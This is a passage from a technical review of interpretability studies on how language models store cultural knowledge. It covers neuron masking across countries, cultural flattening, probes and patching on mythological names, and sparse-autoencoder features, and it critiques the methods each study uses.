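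Some of the other ranks are hard to explain by kinship. Masking China's neurons affected Spain second most, with an average rank of 3.67, ahead of everywhere in Asia except China itself. Masking South Korea's neurons did more damage to China, Indonesia, Spain and Mexico than to North Korea.

One likely reason is that scores for some places fall easily whichever neurons are masked. Spain's average rank under other countries' masks is 5.79 and Indonesia's is 5.88, while Ethiopia's is 12.94. If a model already does badly on Ethiopia, its score there can't fall much further. Almost any disturbance could change a model's answers about Spain if it chooses many of them by a narrow margin.

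A fairer comparison is therefore between a place's rank under one mask and its own average rank, given in the last column. By this measure, the strongest link is still between Indonesia's neurons and West Java, which ranked 5.7 positions higher than usual. The UK ranked 4.5 positions higher than usual under Spain's mask, as did North Korea under South Korea's. The next largest rises were China's under South Korea's mask, at 3.8, and Mexico's under Spain's, at 3.6. The corrected ranks mostly support the claim that related countries share neurons, and they move North Korea ahead of China among the places most affected by South Korea's mask.

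The correction weakens Yamamoto and colleagues' opening example for the claim, that Mexico's neurons affect Spain second most. Spain ranked 2.0 places higher than usual under Mexico's mask, but 2.1 places higher under China's. The evidence for a link between Mexico and Spain comes mainly from the effect of Spain's mask, which hurt Mexico.

Removing Iran's neurons hurt performance most on questions about Iran, followed by Indonesia, Azerbaijan, West Java, Nigeria and Algeria. BLEnD's Nigerian questions concern the north of the country, so all five of these other places have Muslim majorities, and none of the remaining ten does. A grouping by continent would miss this pattern. Shared festivals such as Eid could be part of the reason, since the test covers holidays. But one would think of this grouping only after seeing the ranks, and it fails for Indonesia's neurons, whose removal left Iran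 with an average rank of 11.50 for damage.

Other links also run in only one direction. South Korea's mask put China at 4.33, while China's mask put South Korea at 10.83. Neurons shared by both countries' sets don't seem to fully explain the damage, since either mask would remove them and should harm both countries. A neuron can also fall just short of the cut-off for a country and still matter for it, so masking one country's set could harm another even if the two sets share no neurons.

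Another possible explanation is the question format. BLEnD's wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model may find the Spanish answer partly by recognising the Mexican one and ruling it out. Masking knowledge of Mexico could then lower the score for Spain, even if the model stored the two separately. Repeating the experiment with BLEnD's short-answer questions, which have no options, would test this.

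Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons that seem to be shared between neighbouring countries. In Gemma-3-12B, the top-scoring Iran-specific neuron also had high attribution scores on questions about Azerbaijan, and the top neuron for South Korea also had high scores on questions about North Korea. This is more direct evidence of sharing than the ranks, but it comes from only two neurons out of thousands.

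### Picture questions from 25 cultural groups

Zhao and colleagues measured spillover in accuracy points, which avoids the problem with ranks. They masked the neurons for one cultural group at a time and tested the model on picture questions about all 25 groups. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Pangea-7B, which was trained to cover 39 languages. The table shows the average change in accuracy for three ways of selecting the neurons. A more negative gap means the mask was more specific to its target.

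| Model | Selection method | Target group | Other groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Margin over the runner-up (ConAct) | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 |
| | Distance from the average (MAD) | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 |
| | Low entropy (LAPE) | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| Pangea-7B | Margin over the runner-up (ConAct) | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 |
| | Distance from the average (MAD) | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 |
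| | Low entropy (LAPE) | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Margin over the runner-up (ConAct) | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| | Distance from the average (MAD) | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 |
| | Low entropy (LAPE) | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 |

The ConAct result for Qwen is some of the best evidence that a model keeps cultures at least partly separate. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers changed, whether they had been right or wrong. The targeted mask changed 12.6 percent of answers about the target group and 4.3 percent of answers about other groups. A random mask changed 4.7 percent, so the targeted mask disrupted answers about other groups no more than a random one did.

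Pangea is weaker support than a second model would normally be, because its language component comes from Qwen2-7B, the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two models may therefore organise cultural knowledge in a way that other models don't. In LLaVA, the only unrelated model of the three, the ConAct mask changed 9.6 percent of answers about the target group and 7.6 percent about other groups, while a random mask changed 7.0 percent. Yet LLaVA's neurons varied slightly more in firing rate from culture to culture than Qwen's. Neurons can evidently respond differently to different cultures without mattering more to the model's answers about one culture than another.

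Selecting neurons by low entropy found hardly any specific ones in any model, probably because of how Zhao and colleagues adapted the method. They first collected a pool of active, low-entropy neurons, then assigned each group the ones that fired most often on its questions. Since most neurons fire at nearly the same rate for every group, many groups may have received mostly the same neurons. That would explain why LLaVA lost as much on the other groups as on the target. The result therefore doesn't show whether the MUREL study's entropy method, which doesn't rank the neurons a second time, finds separate cultures.

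ConAct assigns each neuron to a single group, so its sets cannot overlap. This rule doesn't explain why masking one group's neurons lowers other groups' scores only slightly. A neuron assigned to Egypt could still matter for Ethiopia, and masking it would then lower Ethiopia's score.

Zhao and colleagues found that masking Egypt's neurons in Qwen clearly affected its answers to the questions from Oromo-speaking Ethiopia, which they mention as an example of a geographical link. But scores on the questions from Amharic-speaking Ethiopia sometimes improved when they masked other groups' neurons, so being in Africa, or even in Ethiopia, doesn't explain much. The Oromo test has only 107 questions, and with hundreds of pairs of groups, a few large effects would turn up by chance.

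The average loss can also be low when the losses are concentrated in a few related groups. If masking one group's neurons lowered the scores of two related groups by six points each and left the other 22 unchanged, the average loss would be only half a point. The small average spillover in this study is therefore compatible with the links between particular countries in the BLEnD experiment.

To look for such clusters, Zhao and colleagues split two of their pooled groups into smaller ones, again using ConAct in Qwen. Among seven Spanish-speaking countries, masking a country's own neurons lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay. This masking changed 12.0 percent of answers about Chile and 11.4 percent about Uruguay. But masking another Spanish-speaking country's neurons often changed 7.5 to 12 percent of answers, compared with an average of 4.3 percent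 across related and unrelated groups. These countries seem to share many neurons, even though the questions were in English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model combines broadly shared features with country-specific cues, such as landscapes.

Among the six Indian groups, by contrast, masking one group's neurons usually changed only 1.5 to 6.8 percent of answers about another, so there was little sign of sharing. Masking a group's own neurons changed the model's accuracy on that group by between −3.0 and +4.0 points, so there was little sign of separate knowledge either. Masking the neurons for Urdu-speaking India raised accuracy on Tamil-speaking India by 3.7 points, which is four questions out of 107. Tests this small cannot show whether the model distinguishes between traditions within India.

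### Why no neuron belonged to all six cultures

Namazifard and Galke found no pure culture neuron common to all six cultures in MUREL, and took this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their selection method makes it almost impossible to find such a neuron in any model.

The method keeps the one percent of neurons with the lowest entropy. If a neuron fires equally often on k cultures and never on the others, its entropy is

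H = ln k

This is 0 for one culture, 0.69 for two, 1.10 for three and 1.79 for all six. Each additional culture makes a neuron less likely to be selected, and a neuron that responds to all six equally gets the worst possible score.

A neuron that favours some cultures could fire on all six and still have lower entropy, but the activity threshold keeps the reduction small. Suppose a neuron counts for a culture only if it fires on at least half of that culture's tokens, which is close to the threshold that Tang and colleagues' method produced in the largest LLaMA-2. A neuron that counts for all six then has six firing rates between 0.5 and 1, so its entropy is at least about 1.73, or 97 percent of the maximum. It would be selected only if nearly all the other eligible neurons fired even more evenly.

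Namazifard and Galke report that some neurons belong to more than one culture, which the method allows. In the replication by Yamamoto and colleagues, each selected neuron probably belonged to only one. Their six culture sets, before the removal of language neurons, add up to 7,373, which is exactly one percent of the MLP neurons in Gemma-3-12B. The six language sets add up to 7,486, so at least a few neurons belonged to more than one language.

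The empty intersection is consistent with a model that has thousands of neurons for culture in general. Yamamoto and colleagues found such neurons in the same model with a method that doesn't penalise sharing. The two studies seem to contradict each other on this point only because the one that found the empty intersection had already excluded widely shared neurons.

### Do dominant cultures absorb less documented ones?

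Overlap between cultures could be harmful if a model trained on little text about one country attributes to it the habits of a larger or better-documented neighbour. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) call this cultural flattening in *Entangled in Representations*. They looked for it across 14 cultures in three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their method, Culturescope, is based on activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another.

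In one Culturescope example, the model is asked for the most popular domestic holiday destination among people from Greece and answers Zakynthos. Culturescope adds together the model's internal states at the nouns and verbs of this answer to get one vector per layer. It then inserts this vector into a second prompt, which gets the model to list related terms. Here they included Rhodes and Crete, but also Istanbul. Finally, Culturescope discards terms that have little to do with the question.

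To measure flattening, Yu and colleagues first calculated how distinctive each term was for a culture:

expected count = all terms for the culture × share of this term among all terms for all cultures

distinctiveness = (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

A term that comes up no more often than expected has a distinctiveness of zero. The flattening score from culture A to culture B is the sum of A's distinctiveness values over all terms that are also distinctive for B. Suppose a term is expected to come up once each for China and South Korea, but comes up six times for China and twice for South Korea. Its distinctiveness is 25 for China and 1 for South Korea, so it adds 25 to the score from China to South Korea and 1 to the score in the other direction.

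In Llama-3.1-8B, high scores often linked neighbours, for example from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Both pairs also stood out in the masking experiment, where South Korea's neurons mattered for China and Iran's for Azerbaijan. This agreement is useful because the methods are so different, though Culturescope doesn't identify neurons. It also doesn't show whether the model used the listed terms to answer the question. A vector that stands for Zakynthos could simply prompt the model to name other places nearby during the second run.

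Two checks suggest that the terms are at least relevant. When Yu and colleagues added the terms to the original questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 54.6 percent. The resulting terms were much less similar to the question when they inserted random noise instead of the vector.

The main result is that Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, for which the models produced few terms, had weak links to other cultures. This goes against the idea that dominant cultures absorb the least documented ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak links to missing knowledge rather than fairer treatment, since a model can't confuse customs it has hardly learned. Ethiopia's position near the bottom of the masking ranks fits this explanation.

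The models also answered multiple-choice questions with a tempting wrong answer, taken either from a country in the same region or from one whose main language is well represented in training data. They chose the tempting answer 1 to 4 percentage points more often than the average for the other two wrong answers. The countries with well-represented languages include Algeria, China and Iran, so preferring their answers does not necessarily mean preferring Western ones.

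For the four least-resourced cultures, this preference was statistically significant only in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues take this as further evidence that such cultures are less prone to flattening. The preference was indeed smaller for these cultures in all three models with the same-region answers. But with answers from well-represented countries, it was no smaller than average in Llama or Qwen, so the lack of significance in Llama may only reflect the smaller number of questions.

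The flattening score makes cultures with few terms look less flattened, because it is a sum rather than a proportion. If the models had produced half as many terms for China, with the same mix and the same expected shares, the term in the example would have contributed 12.5 instead of 25. A poorly documented culture could have a weak link to its neighbour even if every distinctive term the model produced for it also belonged to that neighbour. Dividing each score by the culture's total distinctiveness would show what share of the little the model has learned about Assam or Ethiopia is also associated with another culture.

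## In which layers does cultural knowledge sit?

A model can get a custom wrong because it never learned the custom, or because what it learned doesn't reach the output. Knowing which layers hold cultural knowledge would help tell these cases apart, but the three main neuron studies locate it in different places.

| Study | Models | Material and method | Where the neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namazifard and Galke | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B | Texts in six languages, firing counts | Upper layers |
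| | Llama-2-7B | The same | Upper layers, with a smaller peak at the bottom |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Six models | Multiple-choice questions in English, attribution scores | Lower to middle layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B | Picture questions in English, firing counts | Mainly layer 0 and layers 6 to 8 of 28 |
| | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | The same | Depends on the selection method |

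### Upper, middle or first layers

Namazifard and Galke found that language neurons and culture neurons were both concentrated in the upper layers, close to the output, of the multilingual models they searched. Pure culture neurons were also concentrated there, but were sparser. Namazifard and Galke think this suggests that models build meaning hierarchically, with more complex content near the top.

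Yamamoto and colleagues found most of their culture-general neurons in the MLP modules of lower and middle layers. They give exact positions for five of the neurons they selected in Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers. All five are in layers 8 to 15, including the top neurons for Iran (layer 8) and South Korea (layer 13). When the researchers masked MLP and attention neurons separately, masking the MLP neurons caused most of the drop in performance on cultural tests.

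The choice of model can't explain this disagreement, because Yamamoto and colleagues found it within a single model, Gemma-3-12B. When they repeated the MUREL procedure, it again selected Chinese neurons in the deeper layers, while their own method selected them in lower and middle layers. The replication therefore reproduced the location reported in the MUREL study, although masking the pure neurons had little effect.

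Zhao and colleagues say in their introduction that culture-specific neurons concentrate in "mid-to-late layers", but their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B show most of them in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, with few in deeper layers. The difference may come from ConAct, the method that isolated cultures best in this model, because it selected neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers than the other methods did. The maps also use a logarithmic colour scale, so a layer that looks only slightly paler than another can contain far fewer neurons.

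In LLaVA, the location of culture-specific neurons depends heavily on the method used to select them. Low-entropy selection favoured the earliest and latest layers, MAD favoured layers 15 to 24, and ConAct selected relatively more neurons in layers 0 to 6. Masking the neurons selected by any of these methods had little culture-specific effect, so their locations are weak evidence of where LLaVA handles particular cultures.

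A culture-sensitive neuron in layer 0 could be responding to visual cues without holding any knowledge of customs. The language model has barely begun to combine the words of the question at that layer, but the picture has already passed through a separate vision network. The picture's tokens may therefore carry information about clothing, buildings or landscape before later layers relate them to the question.

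### From words to meaning and back

Yamamoto and colleagues explain the conflict with the MUREL study by drawing on recent research on multilingual models. According to that research, the early layers map input in any language into a shared internal form, the middle layers process meaning in that form, and the upper layers turn the result back into a particular language. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the MUREL neurons, which they found in the very early and the upper layers, mainly respond to wording typical of a culture. The middle-layer neurons they identified themselves would then supply the cultural knowledge.

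Under this account, the upper-layer peak means nearly the opposite of what Namazifard and Galke took it to mean. The account has some support, since their language neurons peak in the same layers as their culture neurons, and masking either set mostly affected texts in the matching language. *Language Arithmetics* also shows that changing the activity of language neurons can turn an output language on or off, as one would expect if some neurons help put an answer into a particular language. The picture-question results partly fit this account. Zhao and colleagues used only English, so differences between languages could not have affected which neurons they identified, and Qwen showed no strong peak near the output.

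But the methods could produce much of the contrast. On running text, a model predicts the next word at every token, and its upper layers have to help produce that word in the right language. Counting how often neurons fire on Persian, Danish and Chinese texts will therefore tend to identify neurons near the output that distinguish these languages.

Attribution scores on multiple-choice questions are biased toward lower layers. A neuron in the last layer can affect the answer only at the token where the model gives it, while a neuron in layer 10 can also act through every earlier token of the question, because later layers can carry its contribution forward. CULNIG keeps a neuron's highest score over all tokens, so neurons in lower layers have many more chances to score highly.

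The model also answers with only a letter, so it never has to write the name of a dish. CULNIG's control subtracts the scores of neurons that only help the model produce that letter. If some upper-layer neurons turn the idea of a dish into its name, they would have little effect on the results of this test.

Several experiments could test the proposed reconciliation:

- Map the layers again with MUREL translated into English. If the upper-layer neurons track wording in each language, their peak should shrink.
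- Run CULNIG on BLEnD's short-answer questions in local languages. If late neurons help produce local names, more of them should score highly than in the multiple-choice version.
- Mask equally large sets of Iranian neurons from the middle and upper layers. The middle set should matter more for questions about Iran asked in English.

### Eighteen models and 270 mythological names

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen used mythology to test whether 18 open models, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, contain cultural information that they fail to express. They chose 27 roles from a standard index of folklore, such as a sun god, a forest spirit or death personified, and recorded one name for each role in each of ten traditions. Death, for example, is Thanatos in the Greek set, Kalma in the Finnish set and Yama in the Indian set.

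They used a probe to find out whether a model's internal states distinguish the traditions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's states without changing the model. Here, the models read sentences of the form "Kalma embodies the role of death personified", which give the name and the role but not the tradition. For each layer, Chelombitko and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the name to get a vector h. The probe then gave each tradition c a score,

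score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

and predicted the tradition with the highest one. The weights w and b come from training on about 216 of the 270 entries, with the rest held back for testing. Each entry took a turn in the test group.

In each model's best layer, the probe was right 61 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The best layer was early in the Gemma models, near the middle in the Yi models and late in several others.

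The researchers then asked each model for the names directly, for instance who personifies death in Finnish mythology. They used five English wordings and counted an entry as correct if at least three produced the expected name. They left out four entries where a tradition has no matching figure, such as a Finnish survivor of a great flood. The models got only 9 to 43 percent of the names right.

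To check whether the format explained this gap, Chelombitko and colleagues also gave the models a list of the ten names for a role and asked which belonged to a given tradition. Average accuracy was much higher than for free answers:

| Model | Probe | Choosing among ten names | Producing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
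| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Llama-3.2-1B scored low on multiple choice partly because it failed to answer with a letter. Larger models produced more correct names, but the gap between probe and free answers did not close in any model family.

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the differences between traditions but lose them at the readout. The readout is the model's last step, which compares the final state with a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives the best matches the highest probabilities. On this view, a model has the information it needs to name Kalma, but the readout gives something else a higher probability.

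### Why a successful probe is not enough

The probe and the free-answer question test different abilities. The probe works on states from a sentence that already contains "Kalma", while the free-answer question requires the model to retrieve the name. Someone who can tell that Kalma sounds Finnish may still be unable to say who personifies death in Finnish mythology. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model had the right name available when it answered.

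Spelling alone also carries much of the information. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names, and no model states, identified the tradition 60 percent of the time. The probes were 19 points more accurate on average, though the improvement was not statistically significant for the smallest Gemma model. Chelombitko and colleagues also report the result from the best of many layers for each model, which slightly favours the probe.

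A probe shows that information can be read from a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe's own weights to find that information, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern those weights detect. Researchers could test for use by removing that pattern while the model runs and checking whether its answers change.

Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they pair the probe's result for each entry with the model's answer. In every model, the largest group was entries where the probe was right and the answer was wrong, which made up 65 percent of entries on average. But the averages make this almost inevitable. If the probe is right 79 percent of the time and the answers are wrong 74 percent of the time, 58 percent of entries would fall into this group even if the two outcomes were unrelated.

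A probe can also miss information that a model uses, so its accuracy is not an upper limit on what the model knows. Gemma-4-31B chose the right name from the list 95 percent of the time, but its probe reached only 69 percent accuracy. Four other models also did better on the list than their probes.

The multiple-choice test makes a fairer comparison with the probe, but it does not isolate the readout either. Each option comes from a different tradition, so the model can answer a question about Finnish mythology by picking the Finnish name and ignoring the role. A free answer has to fit both the tradition and the role. The expected name is also sometimes debatable. For the supreme sky god of Norse mythology it is Thor, though the researchers note that the chief sky god is Odin. A model that writes "Odin" as a free answer gets no credit, but in the multiple-choice test Thor would be the only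 Norse option.

The wrong answers provide little evidence that famous gods displace the correct ones. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. If Zeus were overriding Kalma at the readout, Zeus would probably appear repeatedly. Varied guesses are more consistent with missing or weak knowledge. The multiple-choice errors do favour Greek figures somewhat, as 49 percent of the errors on Roman roles went to the Greek counterpart, against about 11 percent if errors were spread evenly. A few of these may be artefacts, because the two traditions share names such as Deucalion, who survives the flood in both.

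Models can fail to express cultural knowledge they have. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found gaps of more than 10 percent in most models between prompts that state the cultural context and prompts that leave it implicit. These gaps are evidence of unexpressed knowledge because the same models can produce suitable answers when the context is explicit.

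### Asking about the gods in other languages

If the upper layers express shared knowledge in a particular language, some names might be easier to retrieve in one language than in another. Chelombitko and colleagues therefore repeated the free-answer questions in a modern language for each tradition, such as Finnish for Finnish myths and Italian for Roman ones.

English did slightly better on average, at 23 percent against 19. It led by 24 points on Greek myths and 18 on Egyptian ones, while Chinese and Finnish led by 7 and 6 points on their own traditions. These last two differences are small. Even the two Mesopotamian versions, which were both in English and differed only in wording, scored 4 points apart.

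Comparing individual questions gives clearer evidence that language matters. Success on one wording correlated more strongly with success on another when both were in the same language (0.57 on average) than when they were in different languages (0.29 on average). When an entry counted as correct if either language produced the name, the share of names recovered was 8 points higher than with the better single language.

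The researchers attribute this to a readout that depends on the language of the prompt. But changing the prompt's language alters the model's processing from the first layer on, so the difference could arise much earlier. Models translated most of the questions and no native speakers checked the translations, so some questions may also have been harder to understand.

### Where a copied state changes the answer

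Chelombitko and colleagues used two further methods to find out in which layers the answer forms. One is the logit lens, which applies the model's readout to the states of earlier layers as if they were final. In all 18 models, the first token of the right name did not rank top for even 5 percent of entries until the last 12 percent of layers. The lens can miss information in earlier layers, because those states were not trained to work with the readout.

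The other method is activation patching, which Culturescope also uses. Suppose a model gets two questions about the personification of death, one for Greek mythology and one for Finnish. The researchers copy the residual stream at one layer, at the end of the prompt, from the Greek run into the Finnish run and let the model continue. If "Thanatos" now scores higher than "Kalma", the copied state contains information that favors the Greek answer. Unlike a probe, this intervention changes the model's computation and so gives causal evidence.

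Copying states from early layers had little effect. The effect was largest at a median depth of 89 percent of the way through the model, where the copied state made its own tradition's name score higher in a median of 75 percent of cases. By default, the test covered only every fourth layer, with 20 cases per layer (five roles for each of four pairs of traditions), so 75 percent means 15 cases. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figure is a logit lens estimate, because patching did not work with its usual prompt format.

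A late peak is also partly an artifact of the method. The final state at the end of the prompt determines the next token, so copying that state in full reproduces the other run's preference. In six of the models, the effect was largest at the last layer tested. Copying early states at this position had no effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the information needed for the answer had not yet reached it.

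The information may already have been present at other words in the prompt. An MLP neuron in a middle layer could retrieve something about Kalma at the word "death", and attention could carry it to the end of the prompt several layers later. Patching only the end would then show a late effect even though the retrieval happened earlier. The mythology results are therefore compatible with Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that knowledge of everyday customs sits in the lower and middle layers.

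### Storage, readability and causal use

A layer can matter for cultural knowledge in three ways. Its weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, may store the knowledge. A classifier may be able to extract the knowledge from the layer's activations, the temporary states that the weights produce for each question. And changing those activations may change what the model writes.

Cultural information that a middle layer adds to the residual stream may remain readable in every later layer. A probe that succeeds in layer 40 therefore gives little indication of where the knowledge came from. A large patching effect in layer 40 doesn't show that its weights store the knowledge either, since the layer may only pass on what earlier layers supplied.

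Masking gives better evidence of where cultural knowledge is stored, but masking a neuron that only carries information to a later layer may also lower a model's performance. Some of the neurons on CULNIG's layer maps may therefore not store cultural knowledge.

More detailed patching could separate these roles. Researchers could copy the states at "Finnish", at "death" and at the end of the prompt separately in every layer, then repeat the test with the outputs of single MLP layers instead of the whole residual stream. If copying the output of a middle MLP layer at "death" were enough to change the answer from Kalma to Thanatos, this would be much better evidence that the layer retrieves the name. Running the same test on festivals and table manners would show whether the result extends beyond mythology. Chelombitko and colleagues describe such an extension of their own findings as a conjecture.

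## Is the single neuron the right unit?

Researchers disagree about whether the single neuron is a useful unit for studying cultural knowledge. One neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, so a set of "Iranian" neurons may mix knowledge of Iran with responses to particular words, and masking the set would then remove both. Zou and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on culture neurons and look instead for features, which are directions in a model's internal state that can involve many neurons. But in the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed.

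Doubts about neurons as units of knowledge are older than the search for culture neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues showed in 2024 that methods for editing facts through MLP layers could also edit grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. They concluded that MLP weights store interpretable patterns that do not amount to knowledge. If they are right, masking the Marathi neurons may have removed a learned link between the words "sesame sweet" and "Makar Sankranti" rather than knowledge of the festival. The more recent objection concerns whether one neuron holds one link or parts of many, so it applies even if such links count as knowledge.

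### Three festivals in two neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model packs more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions can point 120 degrees apart. Suppose that a very small invented model represents three festivals in this way:

| Festival | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
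| Nowruz (Iran) | 1 | 0 |
| Chuseok (South Korea) | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Carnival (Spain) | −0.50 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect that a text is about Nowruz by multiplying each neuron's activation by its number in the Nowruz row, adding the two products and setting any negative total to zero. For a text about Nowruz, the result is 1. The same calculation with either of the other two rows gives −0.5, which becomes zero. The model can therefore tell three festivals apart with two neurons.

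The arrangement breaks down when festivals appear together. A text about both Nowruz and Chuseok gives only 0.5 for each, because the two directions partly cancel. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that are rare and seldom occur in the same text. Festivals from distant countries seem to be good candidates.

Masking neuron 1 in this model removes Nowruz entirely and lowers the reading for Chuseok from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who saw this spillover from Iran to South Korea might conclude that the model stores the two traditions together, although each festival has its own direction. Masking neuron 2 leaves Nowruz intact but makes Chuseok and Carnival impossible to tell apart. Masking any single neuron never removes Chuseok alone.

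### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions from a model's internal states. Most SAEs work on the residual stream at one layer. For each state a, the SAE calculates how active each of its features is, then tries to rebuild the state from the active ones:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Here f is the list of feature activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, d₁ is the fixed direction of the first feature, and â is the rebuilt state. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following sum as small as possible:

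loss = (squared distance between a and â) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to describe each state with only a few features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. In the festival example, a successful SAE would turn two activations into three features, one per festival.

Like an MLP neuron, an SAE feature is a number that scales a fixed vector. But the model computes with its neurons, while the features are learned afterwards to summarise its states. The reconstruction loses some information, and an SAE may split one cultural concept into several narrower features, depending on how many features it has. Zou and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

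SAEs can also find features that look meaningful in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" related to emotions. The paper reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A prompt that contains the word "China" differs from one that contains "Iran" before any processing starts, so an SAE trained on a random network could well have a feature that is more active for one of them. Researchers could run the whole search on an untrained copy of the model and count only results that exceed those from the untrained copy.

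### Features for fourteen cultures

Zou and colleagues applied existing SAEs to Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They assembled 1,500 questions for each of 14 countries and regions from BLEnD, NormAd and two international surveys of values and attitudes. For each feature and culture, they then calculated two scores:

specificity = average activation on this culture's questions − average activation on other cultures' questions

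injection effect = average activation on this culture's questions − average activation on the same questions without the country

They selected features that scored high on both. For example, feature 7016 at layer 20 was far more active on questions about China than on any others.

These scores cannot identify features shared by all cultures. Suppose an SAE has a feature for holidays in general, which is equally active for Nowruz, Chuseok and Christmas. Its specificity is zero, and its injection effect is near zero because a question about holidays still mentions holidays after the country is removed. The feature would help the model answer questions about festivals anywhere, but the method would discard it, much as low-entropy selection discards neurons that fire for every culture.

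Zou and colleagues also ran two tests of whether the features respond to meaning rather than wording. In the first, a language model rewrote each question in five ways, and they compared the top features across versions. They report significantly more overlap between versions of the same statement than between unrelated statements from different cultures, but give no figures. In the second, they compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. The top features depended more on format than on culture in early and middle layers, and more on culture from around layer 19. In the final layers, the overlap between the two formats was about 25 percent for the same culture and less than 10 percent for different cultures. With five features per set, a 25 percent overlap would be two shared features out of eight distinct ones.

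Neither test removes the most obvious surface cue, the country's name. "What is the most famous traditional sport in China?" and "Of all traditional sports, the most famous in China is" are worded differently, but a feature that responds to the word "China" would be active on both. The injection effect even favours such a feature, because it measures what changes when the country's name appears. Zou and colleagues could check for this with CountryRC, the reading exercises that Yamamoto and colleagues used to find neurons that track country names. A feature that is as active on those exercises as on questions about food or manners probably tracks the name.

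To test whether the models need the features, Zou and colleagues removed them from the residual stream and asked multiple-choice questions. If x is the state and d is a feature's direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

x′ = x − (d · x)d

In Gemma-2-9B, removing ten features at layer 23 lowered accuracy from 57 to 31 percent. With four options, guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost about 81 percent of its accuracy above chance. Removing ten random features made little difference.

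This is a large effect, but the random features are a weak control. Zou and colleagues chose the features to remove by how active they were, and they note that randomly selected features have activations close to zero. Removing ten of the strongest components of the residual stream might hurt performance on almost any task. A better control would be ten features that are just as active but not specific to any culture.

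Zou and colleagues claim that removing the features selectively harms cultural tasks, but they report no tests on other tasks. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran such tests for the neurons they had identified, they found wider damage, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Similar tests of the SAE features are needed to tell whether Gemma lost its knowledge of customs or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell at nearly the same layer for almost every country, which fits either explanation.

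The results for Llama-3.1-8B strengthen this doubt. Its most sensitive layer was layer 4 of 32, well within the early layers where the top features mainly reflected the question's format. Removing those features could have disrupted how the model processes the question before it retrieves anything about a country.

Zou and colleagues also did not test neurons, so they have not shown that features separate cultures better than neurons do. Comparing their ten features with thousands of culture-general neurons by count is misleading, because a single direction in the residual stream can combine the output of thousands of neurons from all the layers below it.

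### A feature that predicts the answer but barely changes it

A feature can predict very well what a model is about to write and still have little influence on it. Arif and colleagues found such a case when they gave models false statements about local norms. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, and Qwen was the most likely to give advice that matched the documented norm despite the false statement.

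The model receives the country and a false norm, then writes its advice freely. Two other language models, which never see the false norm, judge whether the advice fits the documented norm. If they judge that it does, the answer counts as "resisting", even if it never disputes or mentions the false claim.

Arif and colleagues used SAEs to predict, from a model's internal state just before it starts answering, whether it would resist. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen resisting case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-resisting case from the same country. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

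| Model | Best single feature | Full internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B (from layer 34 of 64) | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

In Qwen, one feature captures at least four fifths of what the full state predicts above chance, while in Llama and Gemma the best feature captures less than half. Arif and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the decision over many directions. Part of the difference may come from the SAEs for these two models, whose reconstruction error was larger than the variation between prompts at almost every layer. All the active features together predicted resistance less well than the full state, at 0.72 for Llama and 0.79 for Gemma.

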